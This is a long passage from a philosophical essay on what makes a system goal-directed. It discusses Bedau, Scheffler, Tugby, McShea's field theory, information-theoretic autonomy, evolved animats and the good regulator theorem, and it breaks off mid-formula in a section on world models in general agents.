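The stricter rule handles the most elaborate of Bedau's pendulums better than a simple inert baseline does. Its steel bob hangs in a gravity-free chamber above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the length of its rubber band. Bedau used this pendulum to show that complicated causes are not enough to give a system a goal. After a nudge, the bob returns if the current is on and drifts away if it is off, so comparing it with an inert baseline would imply that the apparatus has a goal. But the magnet does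 not adjust to the bob's position, so there is no adjustment to disable. If a sensor increased the current whenever the bob strayed, the apparatus would be a simple regulator, and it would seem natural to say that it was keeping the bob in place.

A critic could object that a bowl's shape is as much an arrangement of parts as a governor's linkage, since the marble would roll off if a potter pressed the same clay into a dome. The line between the two cases is probably not perfectly sharp, but they do differ. If someone disconnects the governor, the steam supply can still rise and fall, though no longer in step with the engine's speed. Once the bowl is a dome, however, nothing can push the marble back, even at the wrong moment.

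The philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers a different kind of test in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. When a chameleon catches a fly with its tongue, we may suppose that it wants the fly and has some idea of how to get it. If we then found that one fairly simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, we would probably say "so that's all it was". The marble would fail such a test, but so would the thermostat. Bennett was discussing explanations by wants and thoughts, and his test seems better suited to minds than to goals in general.

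Another option is to accept that the marble has a goal. Tugby asks why a ball in a bowl should not count as goal-directed, but less so than a homing missile because it works in a narrower range of circumstances. He notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener seemed willing to include a compass needle. But ranking cases by their range of circumstances does not always give the order we would expect. A marble in a deep well returns to the bottom from any height inside it, while a household thermostat fails in a heatwave. The stricter baseline is the better reply, and under it the marble, the pendulum and the buffer do not have goals.

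### Does a goal have to be good for something?

Bedau argued, more radically, from the pendulums that no condition on how a system works can separate goals from mere equilibria, because the difference depends on value. The marble's settling need not benefit anyone or anything, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine.

To support this, Bedau asked what would turn the marble and bowl into part of a goal-directed system. Suppose an animal's organ of balance contains a small ball in a bowl-shaped cavity, and the animal stays upright as long as the ball stays at the bottom. Or suppose people use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady. In both cases the ball rolls exactly as before, but its rolling now contributes to a goal. Bedau inferred that the benefit is at least part of what makes the system goal-directed.

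Bedau's notion of benefit is fairly demanding. Water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, such as surviving, even though the plant presumably has no thoughts about water. A whirlpool also needs water to last, but nothing is good or bad for a whirlpool. Bedau acknowledged that explaining this difference would require a theory of value. He offered value as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a goal, and added that the condition may be met if someone merely believed or intended that the system would be of value.

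A defender of the behavioural definition can reply that the animal with the organ of balance also behaves differently from the marble. When the ball in the organ rolls to one side, the animal shifts its weight, and if someone cut the nerve from the organ, the animal could still move but would fall over. Bedau anticipated a reply of this sort and answered that belonging to a larger, more complex system is not enough, since a solar system can be very complex without having goals. But the reply depends on the animal's adjustment, not its complexity, and nothing in the solar system adjusts in this way. The stricter baseline therefore distinguishes the animal from the solar system without mentioning value.

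A system can also regulate its behaviour towards an outcome that has no value. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon might be organised so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. If it followed those people round corners and corrected its aim when they ran, it would be hard to deny that hitting them was its goal. Yet hitting them would benefit nobody, and nobody would have intended it. Bedau could say that the weapon was malfunctioning and that its real goal was still the intended target. That seems to describe the weapon's intended purpose well but its actual behaviour poorly.

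Bedau also objected that theories like Nagel's give defective systems the wrong goals. If a faulty thermostat keeps a room at 35 degrees, the behavioural definition implies that 35 degrees is its goal. This is acceptable if we keep goals separate from functions, because we can still say the thermostat is failing to do its job. This reply is incomplete because Bedau refers to a more general argument, made elsewhere, against every condition of this kind. But his pendulum examples alone do not show that goals require value.

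### The cat at the empty mouse hole

Scheffler criticised theories of goal-directedness in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and again in a 1963 book. According to Tugby, the book describes a cat crouching in front of a mouse hole from which nothing emerges. The cat will catch nothing, and there may be no mouse nearby, but we would still say it was after a mouse.

The behavioural definition can handle this case because it does not require a system to succeed where success is impossible. The empty hole is like the landscape without water. Catching mice is the cat's goal, even on a night when there are none, if it would usually catch them at holes where there are mice and a cat that crouched in places chosen at random would not.

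This reply makes a goal harder to observe. Someone who watches one cat crouch at one empty hole can't tell whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird. To attribute a goal, the observer has to release a mouse, or to have seen this cat or similar cats on other nights. Even a complete film of everything the cat ever did might not be enough, if the cat never met the circumstances that would settle the question. On this view, inferring a goal from observed behaviour depends on assumptions about what the animal would have done in other circumstances.

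Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who probably cried on some nights while his parents slept through it. Since nobody came, nothing that followed could show whether the baby wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Tugby adds that the difficulty goes beyond evidence, because if having a goal consisted only in actual patterns of behaviour, there might be no fact about what the baby wanted.

A goal that someone pursues only once need not be harder to identify than one they pursue often. Suppose a woman searches her late father's house for a letter, finds it, and never does anything like it again. The study is locked, so she looks for the key. The desk is empty, so she tries the attic. Each setback shows what she does when one route fails, so a single search can provide many tests. But if the letter was in an envelope with a photograph, we can't tell from the search which of them she was looking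 for. We would have to know where she would have gone if they had been in different rooms.

Goals that can never be achieved are more of a problem. Tugby mentions scientists looking for a chemical element that does not exist, and an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring in which a man called Smith tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Smith cannot succeed in any environment, so the set E is empty. A condition on every member of an empty set holds automatically, so the definition would give every impossible goal to Smith and to any other object, such as a toaster. To prevent this, we have to require that E contain at least one environment, but then nothing can have an impossible goal.

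Under the definition, Smith could still have the directional goal of going faster, which would account for most of what he does, but not the particular speed he has in mind. One could instead say that Smith's goal depends on a representation inside him, though this raises other difficulties. Tugby considers treating intentional action as a separate form of goal-directedness, which would allow for goals like Smith's but make the theory less unified. The behavioural definition gets this case wrong, but the problem may arise only for creatures that can make plans.

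### Goals and blocked dispositions

The reply about the cat depends on what would happen in other circumstances, so Tugby's comparison with failed definitions of fragility and other dispositions applies to it. Counterexamples to those definitions accumulated, especially in the 1990s, and Tugby shows that critics of theories of goals had often found very similar ones earlier. The table pairs some of his examples.

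| What goes wrong | Disposition | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The disposition or goal disappears when the test begins (a "fink") | A machine cuts the power to a live wire at the instant a conductor touches it | The cat's owner offers it salmon at the moment a mouse appears |
| Something outside prevents the result (an "antidote") | Boron rods stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium | Unusual shadows disorientate a bird of prey, so it wounds its prey without killing it |
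| The result would occur without the disposition or goal (a "mimic") | A foam dish is not fragile, but if struck it would make a noise so annoying that someone would tear it apart | The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it is waiting for a mouse |

The philosopher David Lewis proposed repairing the definition of dispositions by adding the condition that the object keeps, for long enough, the internal property on which its disposition depends. The claim about the cat then becomes that if a mouse appeared and the cat kept certain physical and psychological features, it would catch the mouse. This solves the salmon case, where the salmon changes the cat's state of mind, but not the shadows case, where the bird itself is unchanged.

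Other repairs tend to be circular. Tugby discusses another of Scheffler's examples, a dog shut in a cave and pawing at the door. The dog is trying to get out, but if the door opened on a deep freeze, it might feel the cold on its nose and stay inside. We could add "provided that its goal did not change" to the definition of a goal, but then the definition would mention goals. We could say that the dog would leave in ideal conditions, but we seem to need to know its goal before we can tell which conditions are ideal.

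The behavioural definition avoids some of this by specifying the environments in advance, but as stated it requires a high chance of success in every one of them. If E includes a single frosty night on which the dog would turn back, the dog does not count as having the goal of leaving. It would be better to require success in a large proportion of the environments. The dog would then count as having the goal if someone opened the door on 100 nights and it left on the 97 that were not freezing. Tugby describes a similar proposal about dispositions, by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, as one of the more promising ones, though it has also met objections. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each environment.

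The behavioural definition can handle some versions of the case in which a bird of prey wounds its prey but does not kill it. If shadows are to blame, we can also look at what the bird does in ordinary light, where it kills its prey. If the bird itself is clumsy, changing the place will not help, but we can watch what it does next. If it attacks its wounded prey again, it is not aiming merely to wound. This test does not work for a bird that is too weak ever to make a second attack.

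Tugby proposes that goal-directedness is a real disposition, or "power", of complex systems, which reverses the order of explanation. On this view, a glass would break when struck *because* it is fragile, and what the cat would do in other environments likewise depends on its goal. A power can exist without ever producing its result, so the cat can have the goal of catching a mouse even when the mouse hole is empty.

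This makes sense of failure, but it gives an observer no new way to identify a goal. The evidence is still what the system does when its surroundings vary. Tugby accepts that patterns in this behaviour can be evidence of goals but denies that goals consist of them. Someone could therefore accept that powers exist and still use the behavioural definition as a test.

The proposal also has to explain how a power can be directed towards something that never happens. Tugby favours a Platonic answer, on which types of outcome exist as abstract objects even if they never occur. Smith's behaviour could then be directed towards the type *travelling faster than light*. Tugby doubts that this would work for someone trying to prove a false mathematical conjecture, because there may be no type corresponding to a logical impossibility. This seems a lot of metaphysics to accept in order to explain the behaviour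 of a cat that doesn't find what it is looking for, especially if it still leaves out some failed searches.

### Too many goals

Scheffler used the bowl of cream to show that the same behaviour can fit many goals. The cat would pursue a mouse if one appeared, but it would also pursue cream, so judging by what it would do, it seems to have both goals at once. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

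We can answer him by distinguishing what the cat would do in general from what its present crouching depends on. Suppose someone blocks the mouse hole, and the cat moves to another hole that smells of mice. Its crouching then depends on signs of mice, and a bowl of cream would end the crouching instead of completing it. Tugby distinguishes active goals, like those of a missile in flight, from latent ones, like those of a missile in its holding bay. In these terms, the cat's goal of getting cream is latent while it waits for the mouse.

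The definition also seems to count side effects as goals. A deer that walks to water gets tired in every landscape, and a dead deer does not, so getting tired counts as a directional goal if the baseline is inert. The random baseline removes this goal, as it did for the distance the bacterium swam.

Comparison with the random baseline does not rule out other side effects, because they happen only when the deer succeeds. Whenever it drinks from a stream, it wets its muzzle, which a deer wandering at random would do much less often. To separate the two outcomes, someone could interfere with one and leave the other alone. If a keeper wetted the deer's muzzle with a sponge and it still went to the stream, a wet muzzle would not be enough to satisfy it. Like Powers's test, this identifies a goal by the disturbances the animal opposes, and the deer does not oppose disturbances to its side effects.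 If the keeper carried it 2 of the 3 kilometres to the stream, it would walk the last kilometre and drink, without walking an extra 2 to get as tired as usual.

Experiments of this kind rule out most unwanted goals, but only when one outcome can occur without the other. A deer cannot drink a litre of water without leaving a litre less outside its body. No change of landscape or baseline separates these two outcomes, so they pass or fail every behavioural test together. Anyone explaining why the deer drinks would mention the water it gains, not the water the rest of the world loses. The definition gives no reason for that choice, even if we say that the two are the same outcome under two descriptions.

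## Does the regularity come from the system or from its surroundings?

A bacterium climbing a nutrient gradient stops if it dies, but a live one also stops if someone stirs the liquid until the nutrient is evenly spread. The baselines used so far change the system and leave its surroundings alone, so we attribute the climb to the bacterium when we use them. The biologist Daniel McShea attributes it mostly to the gradient. In his view, a larger structure around a goal-directed thing guides it.

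### Guidance by a larger field

In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) use the term *field* for any larger physical structure that contains the thing it guides. For a moth, the field is the light around a bulb, and for some sea turtles returning to the beach where they hatched, it is the Earth's magnetic field. Fields need not be smooth or simple. The wall of a balloon is a field for the gas molecules inside it, and the laws and customs that govern paying for chewing gum at a petrol station are also a field.

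Babcock and McShea's main example is a homing torpedo. Noise from the target ship spreads through the water, so the torpedo can detect the ship's direction from anywhere within range. If a current drags it off course, it is still surrounded by the sound and can turn back, which makes it persistent. It can also find the ship from any release point within range, which makes it plastic. They call this kind of guidance "upper direction" and contrast it with "lateral direction", as when one billiard ball strikes another. A struck ball may roll towards a pocket, but if something deflects it, nothing brings it back on course.

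The guided thing also needs some freedom. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that persistence and plasticity arise when the field only partly directs a thing and local forces let it wander. A bead on a wire cannot stray, so it has no deviations to correct. A molecule drifting through empty space can stray, but there is no field to bring it back.

Babcock and McShea accept that a torpedo needs its electronics and a moth needs its neurons, but they classify these as mechanism, not guidance, because neither contains information about where the ship or the bulb is. They treat sunflowers the same way. Young sunflowers have an internal daily clock, and they turn from east to west during the day by growing faster on one side. But they stop turning this way in a greenhouse with a fixed light, so Babcock and McShea conclude that the sun supplies the direction. The sun less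 easily explains why young sunflowers swing back to face east before dawn, when there is no sunlight to follow.

Babcock and McShea offer this as a regularity about goal-directed systems, not as a definition, so the fact that a bowl would count as a field for a marble is not an objection to it. They also make the bolder claim that guidance *always* comes from outside the system.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

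Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed a way to measure both properties. They define persistence as how much more likely something is than chance to move towards its goal from wherever it happens to be:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that lead towards the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. The persistence, P, is 1 if every move leads towards the goal and 0 if the moves are no better than chance. On an open line, R is a half. At the edge of a grid, only one of the three possible moves may lead towards the goal, which makes R a third. A system that moves towards the goal two-thirds of the time there has a persistence of 0.5.

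To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope. Something that always heads straight for the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds 2 metres to the path, the plasticity is 0.5.

They tried the measures on recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with a gradient of an attractive chemical, and on a person looking for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person slid one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid, starting from the centre, and repeated the search 40 times with the heat source in different places.

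| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 grid units |
| Plasticity | 0.71 and 0.50, for two different finishing lines | 0.18 |

Lee and McShea take these figures as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and that goal-directedness is a matter of degree. They draw no conclusions about the two species, because the tasks were so different.

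The figures for the bacteria are weaker evidence of independence than they look. A persistence of 0.04 means that only 52 per cent of moves went the right way. If all moves were the same length, a bacterium would swim 25 units on average for each unit of progress, but the measured slopes were about 1.4 and 2. This is probably because Lee and McShea could calculate plasticity only from the few bacteria that reached the finishing line during the recording. They saw no reason for this to bias the slope, but the longest paths were the most likely to be missing. Their thought experiment is more convincing. A person who zigzags so that nearly every step brings them slightly closer has high persistence but takes a very long path.

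The search for heat provides some support for fields. On average, the person began to feel the heat about 4 grid units (10 centimetres) from its source, and persistence was significantly higher within that distance than beyond it. But persistence was still above zero on average where the person could feel nothing. Lee and McShea attribute this to the visible edges of the plate and to a systematic search of unexplored areas. The edges are part of the surroundings, but the person had to remember where the finger had already been to search systematically.

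The measures do not depend on the theory of fields. They cannot show whether something has a goal, because an experimenter has to know where the goal is before counting any move as good. Lee and McShea also say the measures would be hard to apply to internal goals, such as human desires.

### Targets that seem to be set inside

A person's body stays at about 37 degrees in a room at 17 or at 27, and nothing in either room sets 37 as the target. During a fever, the same person in the same room may hold a temperature of 39, so the change of target can't come from the room.

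Thermostats are similar, since two of them in identical houses can hold different temperatures. Lee and McShea describe the temperature of the house as goal-directed and the heating system as what directs it. On that description, the dial that sets the target is outside the thing with the goal. If we instead treat the whole heating system as having the goal, the dial is inside it, so whether the target is external depends on where we draw the boundary.

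Babcock and McShea draw boundaries in a similar way when they argue that chemical gradients and other "morphogenetic fields" guide a growing embryo. These fields are inside the embryo but surround its cells. In sea urchins, one of them seems to guide the skeleton-building cells into place. The genes inside a cell contain no map of the body. If they had to guide development alone, they would be like the software of a self-driving car with no road map or GPS, which would need every turn of the wheel programmed in advance for every possible trip.

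This is a good argument against the idea that genes contain a detailed plan. But Babcock and McShea also accept that whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat depends mainly on its genes. A field may guide where a cell goes, but which animal the cells form seems closer to the goal of development.

They also consider an organism that moves towards light at one stage of life and away from it at another, because a gene has switched. The table shows which way the organism moves.

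| | Light on the left | Light on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Light-seeking stage | Left | Right |
| Light-avoiding stage | Right | Left |

Babcock and McShea reply that there are probably two goal-directed systems here. The light directs the organism, whichever way it moves, and some larger field in the body directs the gene switch. However, an organism can use the same gradient of light to move towards the light or towards the dark, so the gradient does not determine which end is the goal.

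Babcock and McShea would then look for an outside source for the setting of the switch. They trace the fields in the body to natural selection, which they regard as guidance by the species' ecology. They treat human intentions similarly. A desire to buy bread keeps bringing a person's thoughts back to bread, even after a 20-minute phone call, so they regard the desire as a field around conscious thought. The desire may come from the smell of a bakery or from an advertisement. If nothing nearby explains an attitude, as with a baby's apparently innate fear of spiders, they appeal to brain development and the evolution of the species.

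These replies replace the question of what guides behaviour now with the question of what produced the system in the past, and Pittendrigh thought biologists should keep the two apart. Nearly everything is also inside something larger, so a search for an outside influence will almost always find one, but that doesn't show that the influence set the goal. For example, two people may smell the same bread, and only one of them may go into the bakery.

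Desert ants are a harder test of whether guidance must come from outside. After a winding search for food, an ant heads straight home across bare ground, using the sky as a compass and keeping track of how far it has walked in each direction. If someone carries it 10 metres east just before it sets off, it walks to a spot about 10 metres east of its nest and searches there, so no field spreading out from the nest is guiding it. McShea could point out that without such a field, the ant fails to correct for being carried. But it does correct for detours it walks itself, so some of its persistence comes from information it has stored.

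### Measuring autonomy in bits

One way to state the internal answer is to ask how much of what a system does next depends on its own present state. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure of this in a working paper, and *Autonomy* (2008) is a later version. The measure uses *mutual information*, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

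H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain. In general, it is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that X has the value x. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone learns Y.

Write S for the system's present state, S′ for its next state and E for the state of the environment. The autonomy of the system is then

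I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

This is how much the system's present state helps to predict its next state if we already know the environment. *Autonomy* uses the whole history of the environment, but one step is enough for the examples here. Suppose the system and the environment each contain one bit, and both bits are independent tosses of a fair coin.

| How the system sets its next bit | H(S′ given E) | H(S′ given S and E) | Autonomy |
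|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips its own bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Combines both bits by exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always sets it to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exclusive-or gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Although this system scores 1, neither its own bit nor the environment's bit helps predict the system's next bit unless we know both. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) calls such cases synergistic, because neither the system nor the environment alone predicts much. The organism that sometimes avoids light is another example. If both stages are equally common and the light is equally often on each side, knowing only the stage or only the side leaves an even chance that the organism will move left. Its direction depends on both, so it would be arbitrary to credit either one alone. *Autonomy* acknowledges that its measure has not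 solved this problem.

The measure can also underestimate a system's autonomy. Suppose a forgetful man decides each evening whether to swim or run the next day, writes his decision in a diary, and follows the diary in the morning. If the diary counts as part of his environment, his measured autonomy is 0, because his decision adds no information about what he will do once we have read the diary. *Autonomy* recommends ignoring the environment when the system fully controls it and using I(S′; S) instead, which is 1 if he is equally likely to choose either activity. When the system and environment influence each other, the observed states may not show which of them caused a pattern. *Autonomy* resolves this ambiguity with a causal version of the measure, which requires knowing how the two interact.

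The last row of the table shows why autonomy does not measure whether a system has a goal. If a thermostat held a room at exactly 20 degrees, the room's temperature would score 0, since there would be no uncertainty about it to reduce. The heater's output would also score 0 if the weather fully determined it. But a bit that keeps flipping gets the highest possible score without keeping anything steady or moving it in one direction. The flipping bit does have memory, which Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also called *Autonomy*, found to be closely related to autonomy.

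The thermostat's score changes if we vary its target. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the dial is at 18 or 22. The present temperature reveals which, and the weather doesn't, so the present temperature supplies one bit about the next temperature. This fits the idea that the target is inside the heating system. But a brick painted red or blue at random would also score one bit for its colour, so we still need a baseline to show that the thermostat acts to keep the room at its temperature.

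### Two artificial organisms with equal success

In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis examines what it takes for a system to have goals by looking inside simple simulated organisms called animats. In the simulation, blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. Each animat could move one step left or right at a time, and had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its sensors detected only whether a block was above them, so it needed some memory to work out a block's size and direction.

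An animat's brain had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. Each element was either on or off and followed a fixed rule. The brains began with no connections, and mutation and selection shaped them over 60,000 generations. Of 50 separate populations, 13 produced animats that handled every block correctly. Albantakis compared two of these animats. One had a *feedforward* brain, in which signals passed from the sensors towards the motors, and the other had an *integrated* brain, in which two hidden elements also affected each other. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, an earlier study of such animats, allows single elements in a feedforward brain to feed back to themselves, which gives the brain some memory.

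The comparison used integrated information theory, which concerns how the parts of a system constrain one another. The analysis considers every state the system could be in, including states that might never occur during the task. For each element or group of elements, it calculates how far its present state narrows down the system's possible states one step earlier and one step later. A number called Φ measures, roughly, how much of this information we lose by dividing the system where the loss is smallest.

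In the feedforward brain, Φ is 0 because at least one part is not constrained by the rest. In the other brain, the two linked hidden elements have a Φ above 0 and form a small unit that is partly independent of its surroundings. The brain as a whole does not form such a unit, because its sensors respond only to the environment and its motors send nothing back to the other elements.

Albantakis concludes that to assess whether goals are meaningful *for the system*, we need to understand what the system is as well as what it does. An observer can correctly say that both animats try to catch small blocks, but this describes the task and may not describe anything that matters to the animats. She argues that the feedforward animat is not a unified thing that a goal could matter to. She doesn't claim that the integrated animat has goals of its own. In her view, such goals require integration, but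 they also have other requirements, which two linked elements fall far short of meeting.

Anyone who identifies goals by behaviour will object that two systems that behave alike should have the same goals. Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network with enough elements and time could in principle perform any task. So for any integrated system that we are confident has a goal, someone could build a feedforward one that did the same task just as well. Saying that only one of them had the goal would not help us predict how either would perform.

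The animats do not quite present that case, because the 13 successful populations did equally well using a variety of strategies. Even if two animats moved identically for every block, they might respond differently if someone flipped one of their hidden elements halfway through a trial. The behavioural definition can take account of this internal perturbation without mentioning Φ. If the two still behaved alike after every such change, it would be hard to justify saying they had different goals in the behavioural sense.

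Integration is not enough for a goal in that sense either, because two elements that only copied each other's states would constrain each other without pursuing anything. Φ is better understood as evidence about whether there is a single system that could have a goal.

In practice, behaviour and structure may be related. About half of the animats that performed the simple task perfectly had none of the connections that integration requires. Animats tended to evolve more integrated brains when they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid those of sizes 4 and 5, which needs more memory. Albantakis suggests that integrated brains need fewer elements and connections for such tasks. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) extended this approach to agents that had evolved to navigate, with separate measures for what they did and how they were built.

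### What "internal" can still mean

Babcock and McShea reject internal sources of direction largely because they associate such sources with vital forces and mysterious natures. But a thermostat's dial and the state of a gene are ordinary physical facts, and so is whatever makes an animal seek light. A later paper, *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2024), explains goal-directedness by mechanisms as well as fields. This is easier to accept than the claim that guidance always comes from outside, because it allows the system to determine how it responds to the direction it receives.

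We can separate the contributions of the system and its surroundings by changing one at a time. If we move the lamp, a light-seeking organism takes a different route but still ends up at the light. If we leave the lamp in place and replace the organism with a light-avoiding one, the new organism ends up away from the light. The goal is internal in the sense that it stays with the organism when the surroundings change, though the organism may still need a field to guide it there. Tugby's comparison of goals with dispositions helps explain how both can be true. Sugar needs water to dissolve, but sand does not dissolve in the same water, so we attribute the solubility to the sugar.

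The same test can correct a mistaken attribution. Suppose a dog drives a flock of sheep into a pen from any part of a field. Sheep that wandered at random would rarely all end up there, so if every environment we consider contains this dog, the behavioural definition implies that entering the pen is the flock's goal. But the flock goes to the far gate if we replace the dog with one trained to drive sheep there, and a different flock still goes into the pen if we keep the original dog. The sheep contribute a tendency to move away from dogs, and a flock that ran towards dogs would probably never reach the pen.

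## Must the system contain a representation of its goal?

A sheepdog probably has some idea of the pen before any sheep are in it. A thermostat has only a dial, and a bacterium swimming up a gradient seems to have nothing inside it that stands for the richer end. Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) divides theories of goals into externalist ones, which identify a goal from outward behaviour, sometimes together with its benefits, and internalist ones, which require the behaviour to come from a certain kind of inner state. Woodfield was an internalist, and in his central cases the inner state is a *representation*, which stands for something else as a mark on a map stands for a town.

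### Desires, beliefs and their analogues

Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983), in a review of the book, describe why Woodfield thought behaviour was not enough. A fish struggling in a net is trying to escape even if it never succeeds. The cat at the empty mouse hole raises the same problem, and an externalist can respond by pointing to what the fish would do in a looser net. Woodfield also objected that different goals can lead to the same final state, so the final state can't show which goal an animal had. He concluded that reliably reaching an end is evidence that a system is directed at it, but does not make it so.

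He then considered an externalist theory that also requires the behaviour to benefit the animal. As a counterexample, he imagined a calf with a genetic abnormality that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. The calf gets nothing from the tail but still seems to be after it. This is a good objection to requiring a benefit, but it gives no reason to look inside the calf. If the calf finds the tail from either side of the cow and follows when she walks away, the behavioural definition already implies that sucking the tail is its goal.

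Woodfield's own analysis uses desires and beliefs. "Peter took an antibiotic to cure his flu" means, roughly, that Peter took it because he wanted to cure his flu and believed that an antibiotic would help. Antibiotics do not work against flu, but Peter's false belief can still explain why he took one. Woodfield added that the desire and belief must make Peter want to take the antibiotic, which leads to an inner state that controls the action once he thinks the time is right. Without a condition like this, the analysis would also cover a man who had the desire and the belief but swallowed the pill absent-mindedly with his vitamins.

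Plants and simple animals presumably have no desires or beliefs, so Woodfield allowed for inner states analogous to them. Nagel objected that this would not cover a tadpole turning into a frog. Something in the tadpole's genes may represent the adult form, but it does not resemble a desire in any useful way. In *Goal attributions in biology*, Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole but thinks representation may still be worth keeping as an idea. A system could contain a representation of its goal, compare its actual state with it and reduce the difference, without being conscious of doing so. Okasha says that some animal behaviour works this way and some does not, and that it is controversial whether genes represent anything.

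Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept Woodfield's analysis of purposeful action but object that desire and belief may be as hard to explain as goals. Woodfield's suggestion that thermostats might not have goals at all, and that we project the builder's purpose onto them, is also open to question. Projection may explain why people say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, but the thermostat would keep the room at that temperature however people described it.

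### What the good regulator theorem proves

Cybernetics provides a different argument for inner representations. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. People often take this to mean that anything that controls its surroundings must contain a representation of them. For example, *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) says that, in Conant and Ashby's view, a good regulator of a system "must contain a good approximation of that system".

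The theorem proves much less. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, it shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way.

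In the greenhouse with nine kinds of weather and three fan settings, for example, the best plan always uses the same setting for the same weather, and it uses each setting for three kinds of weather. Someone who could see only the fan would therefore know that the weather was one of three kinds. In this limited sense, the fan's setting is a model of the weather. But if one setting were best in all weathers, a fan stuck at that setting would also satisfy the theorem, and its setting would reveal nothing about the weather. In either case, the model is of the weather and not of the temperature the gardener wants.

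### A heater with two states

Virgo and colleagues ask whether a regulator *has* a model, rather than whether it *is* one. By this they mean that an observer can interpret the regulator's states as beliefs that change sensibly as new information arrives. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator this way, under a fairly minimal definition of regulation.

Suppose a room has four possible temperatures: cold, cool, warm and hot. Each minute, it becomes one step warmer if the heater is on and one step cooler if the heater is off, unless it is already at that end of the scale. The heater then senses the new temperature and switches on if the room is cold or cool, and off if the room is warm or hot. An observer decides that cool and warm are acceptable. The *good set* contains the four combinations of heater state (on or off) and acceptable temperature.

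| Heater now | Room now | Room a minute later | Heater a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Cool | Warm | Off |
| Off | Warm | Cool | On |
| On | Warm | Hot | Off |
| Off | Cool | Cold | On |

The combinations in the top two rows lead to each other, so a system that starts in either stays at an acceptable temperature for ever. Together they form a *regulating set*, a set of acceptable combinations that the system never leaves once it is in the set. The other two combinations lead straight to a room that is too hot or too cold.

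The *belief map* assigns to each state of the heater the room temperatures paired with it in the regulating set. We interpret the heater as believing that the room is cool when the heater is on and warm when it is off. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who believed that the room was cool and turned on the heating would expect the room to be warm a minute later, and the heater switches to the state paired with "warm". The *normative map* assigns to each state of the heater the temperatures that the observer accepts, which here are both cool and warm, whether the heater is on or off.

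Virgo and colleagues prove that for a given good set and regulating set, an agent is a good regulator exactly when it passes the corresponding test for beliefs and wants. The test requires that the agent's beliefs change consistently, that every situation it believes possible is acceptable, and that at least one of its states comes with a belief that could be true. The theorem also covers an animal that regulates its own body temperature, but the model is still of the animal's surroundings.

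The model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "beliefs" never change and there is little point in taking them seriously. At the other extreme, they describe a detective who searches for clues and gradually rules out suspects. The detective's inner states depend closely on what happens outside, so the belief map would reflect real knowledge of the case.

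Even a belief map that changes over time does not show that a system can correct errors. Suppose we replace the heater with a timer that ignores the room and alternates between on and off. The timer has the same regulating set as the heater, and therefore the same beliefs. Now suppose someone opens a window while the room is warm and the heating is off, and the room suddenly becomes cool. The timer will leave the room alternating between cold and cool for ever, whereas the heater with the sensor would return it to its normal cycle within a few minutes. Both count as good regulators under the theorem, because it requires only that some starting point works. The behavioural definition also requires the system to cope with perturbations.

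The example also shows why having a model in this sense differs from representing a goal. If the observer decided that any temperature except hot was acceptable, the normative map would change to cold, cool or warm, but the belief map could stay the same and the heater would not change. Virgo and colleagues say that the observer supplies the good set, so their theorem does not show that the goal is inside the system.

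### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues study agents that can pursue many different goals. Each agent receives a goal as an instruction, along with the history so far, and responds with an action. A goal is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching a door and then a window, or a choice between such sequences.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the probabilities governing it never change. They also assume that the agent can see which state the environment is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The agent must also be competent, meaning that its chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

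Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would respond to different goals can work out how its environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

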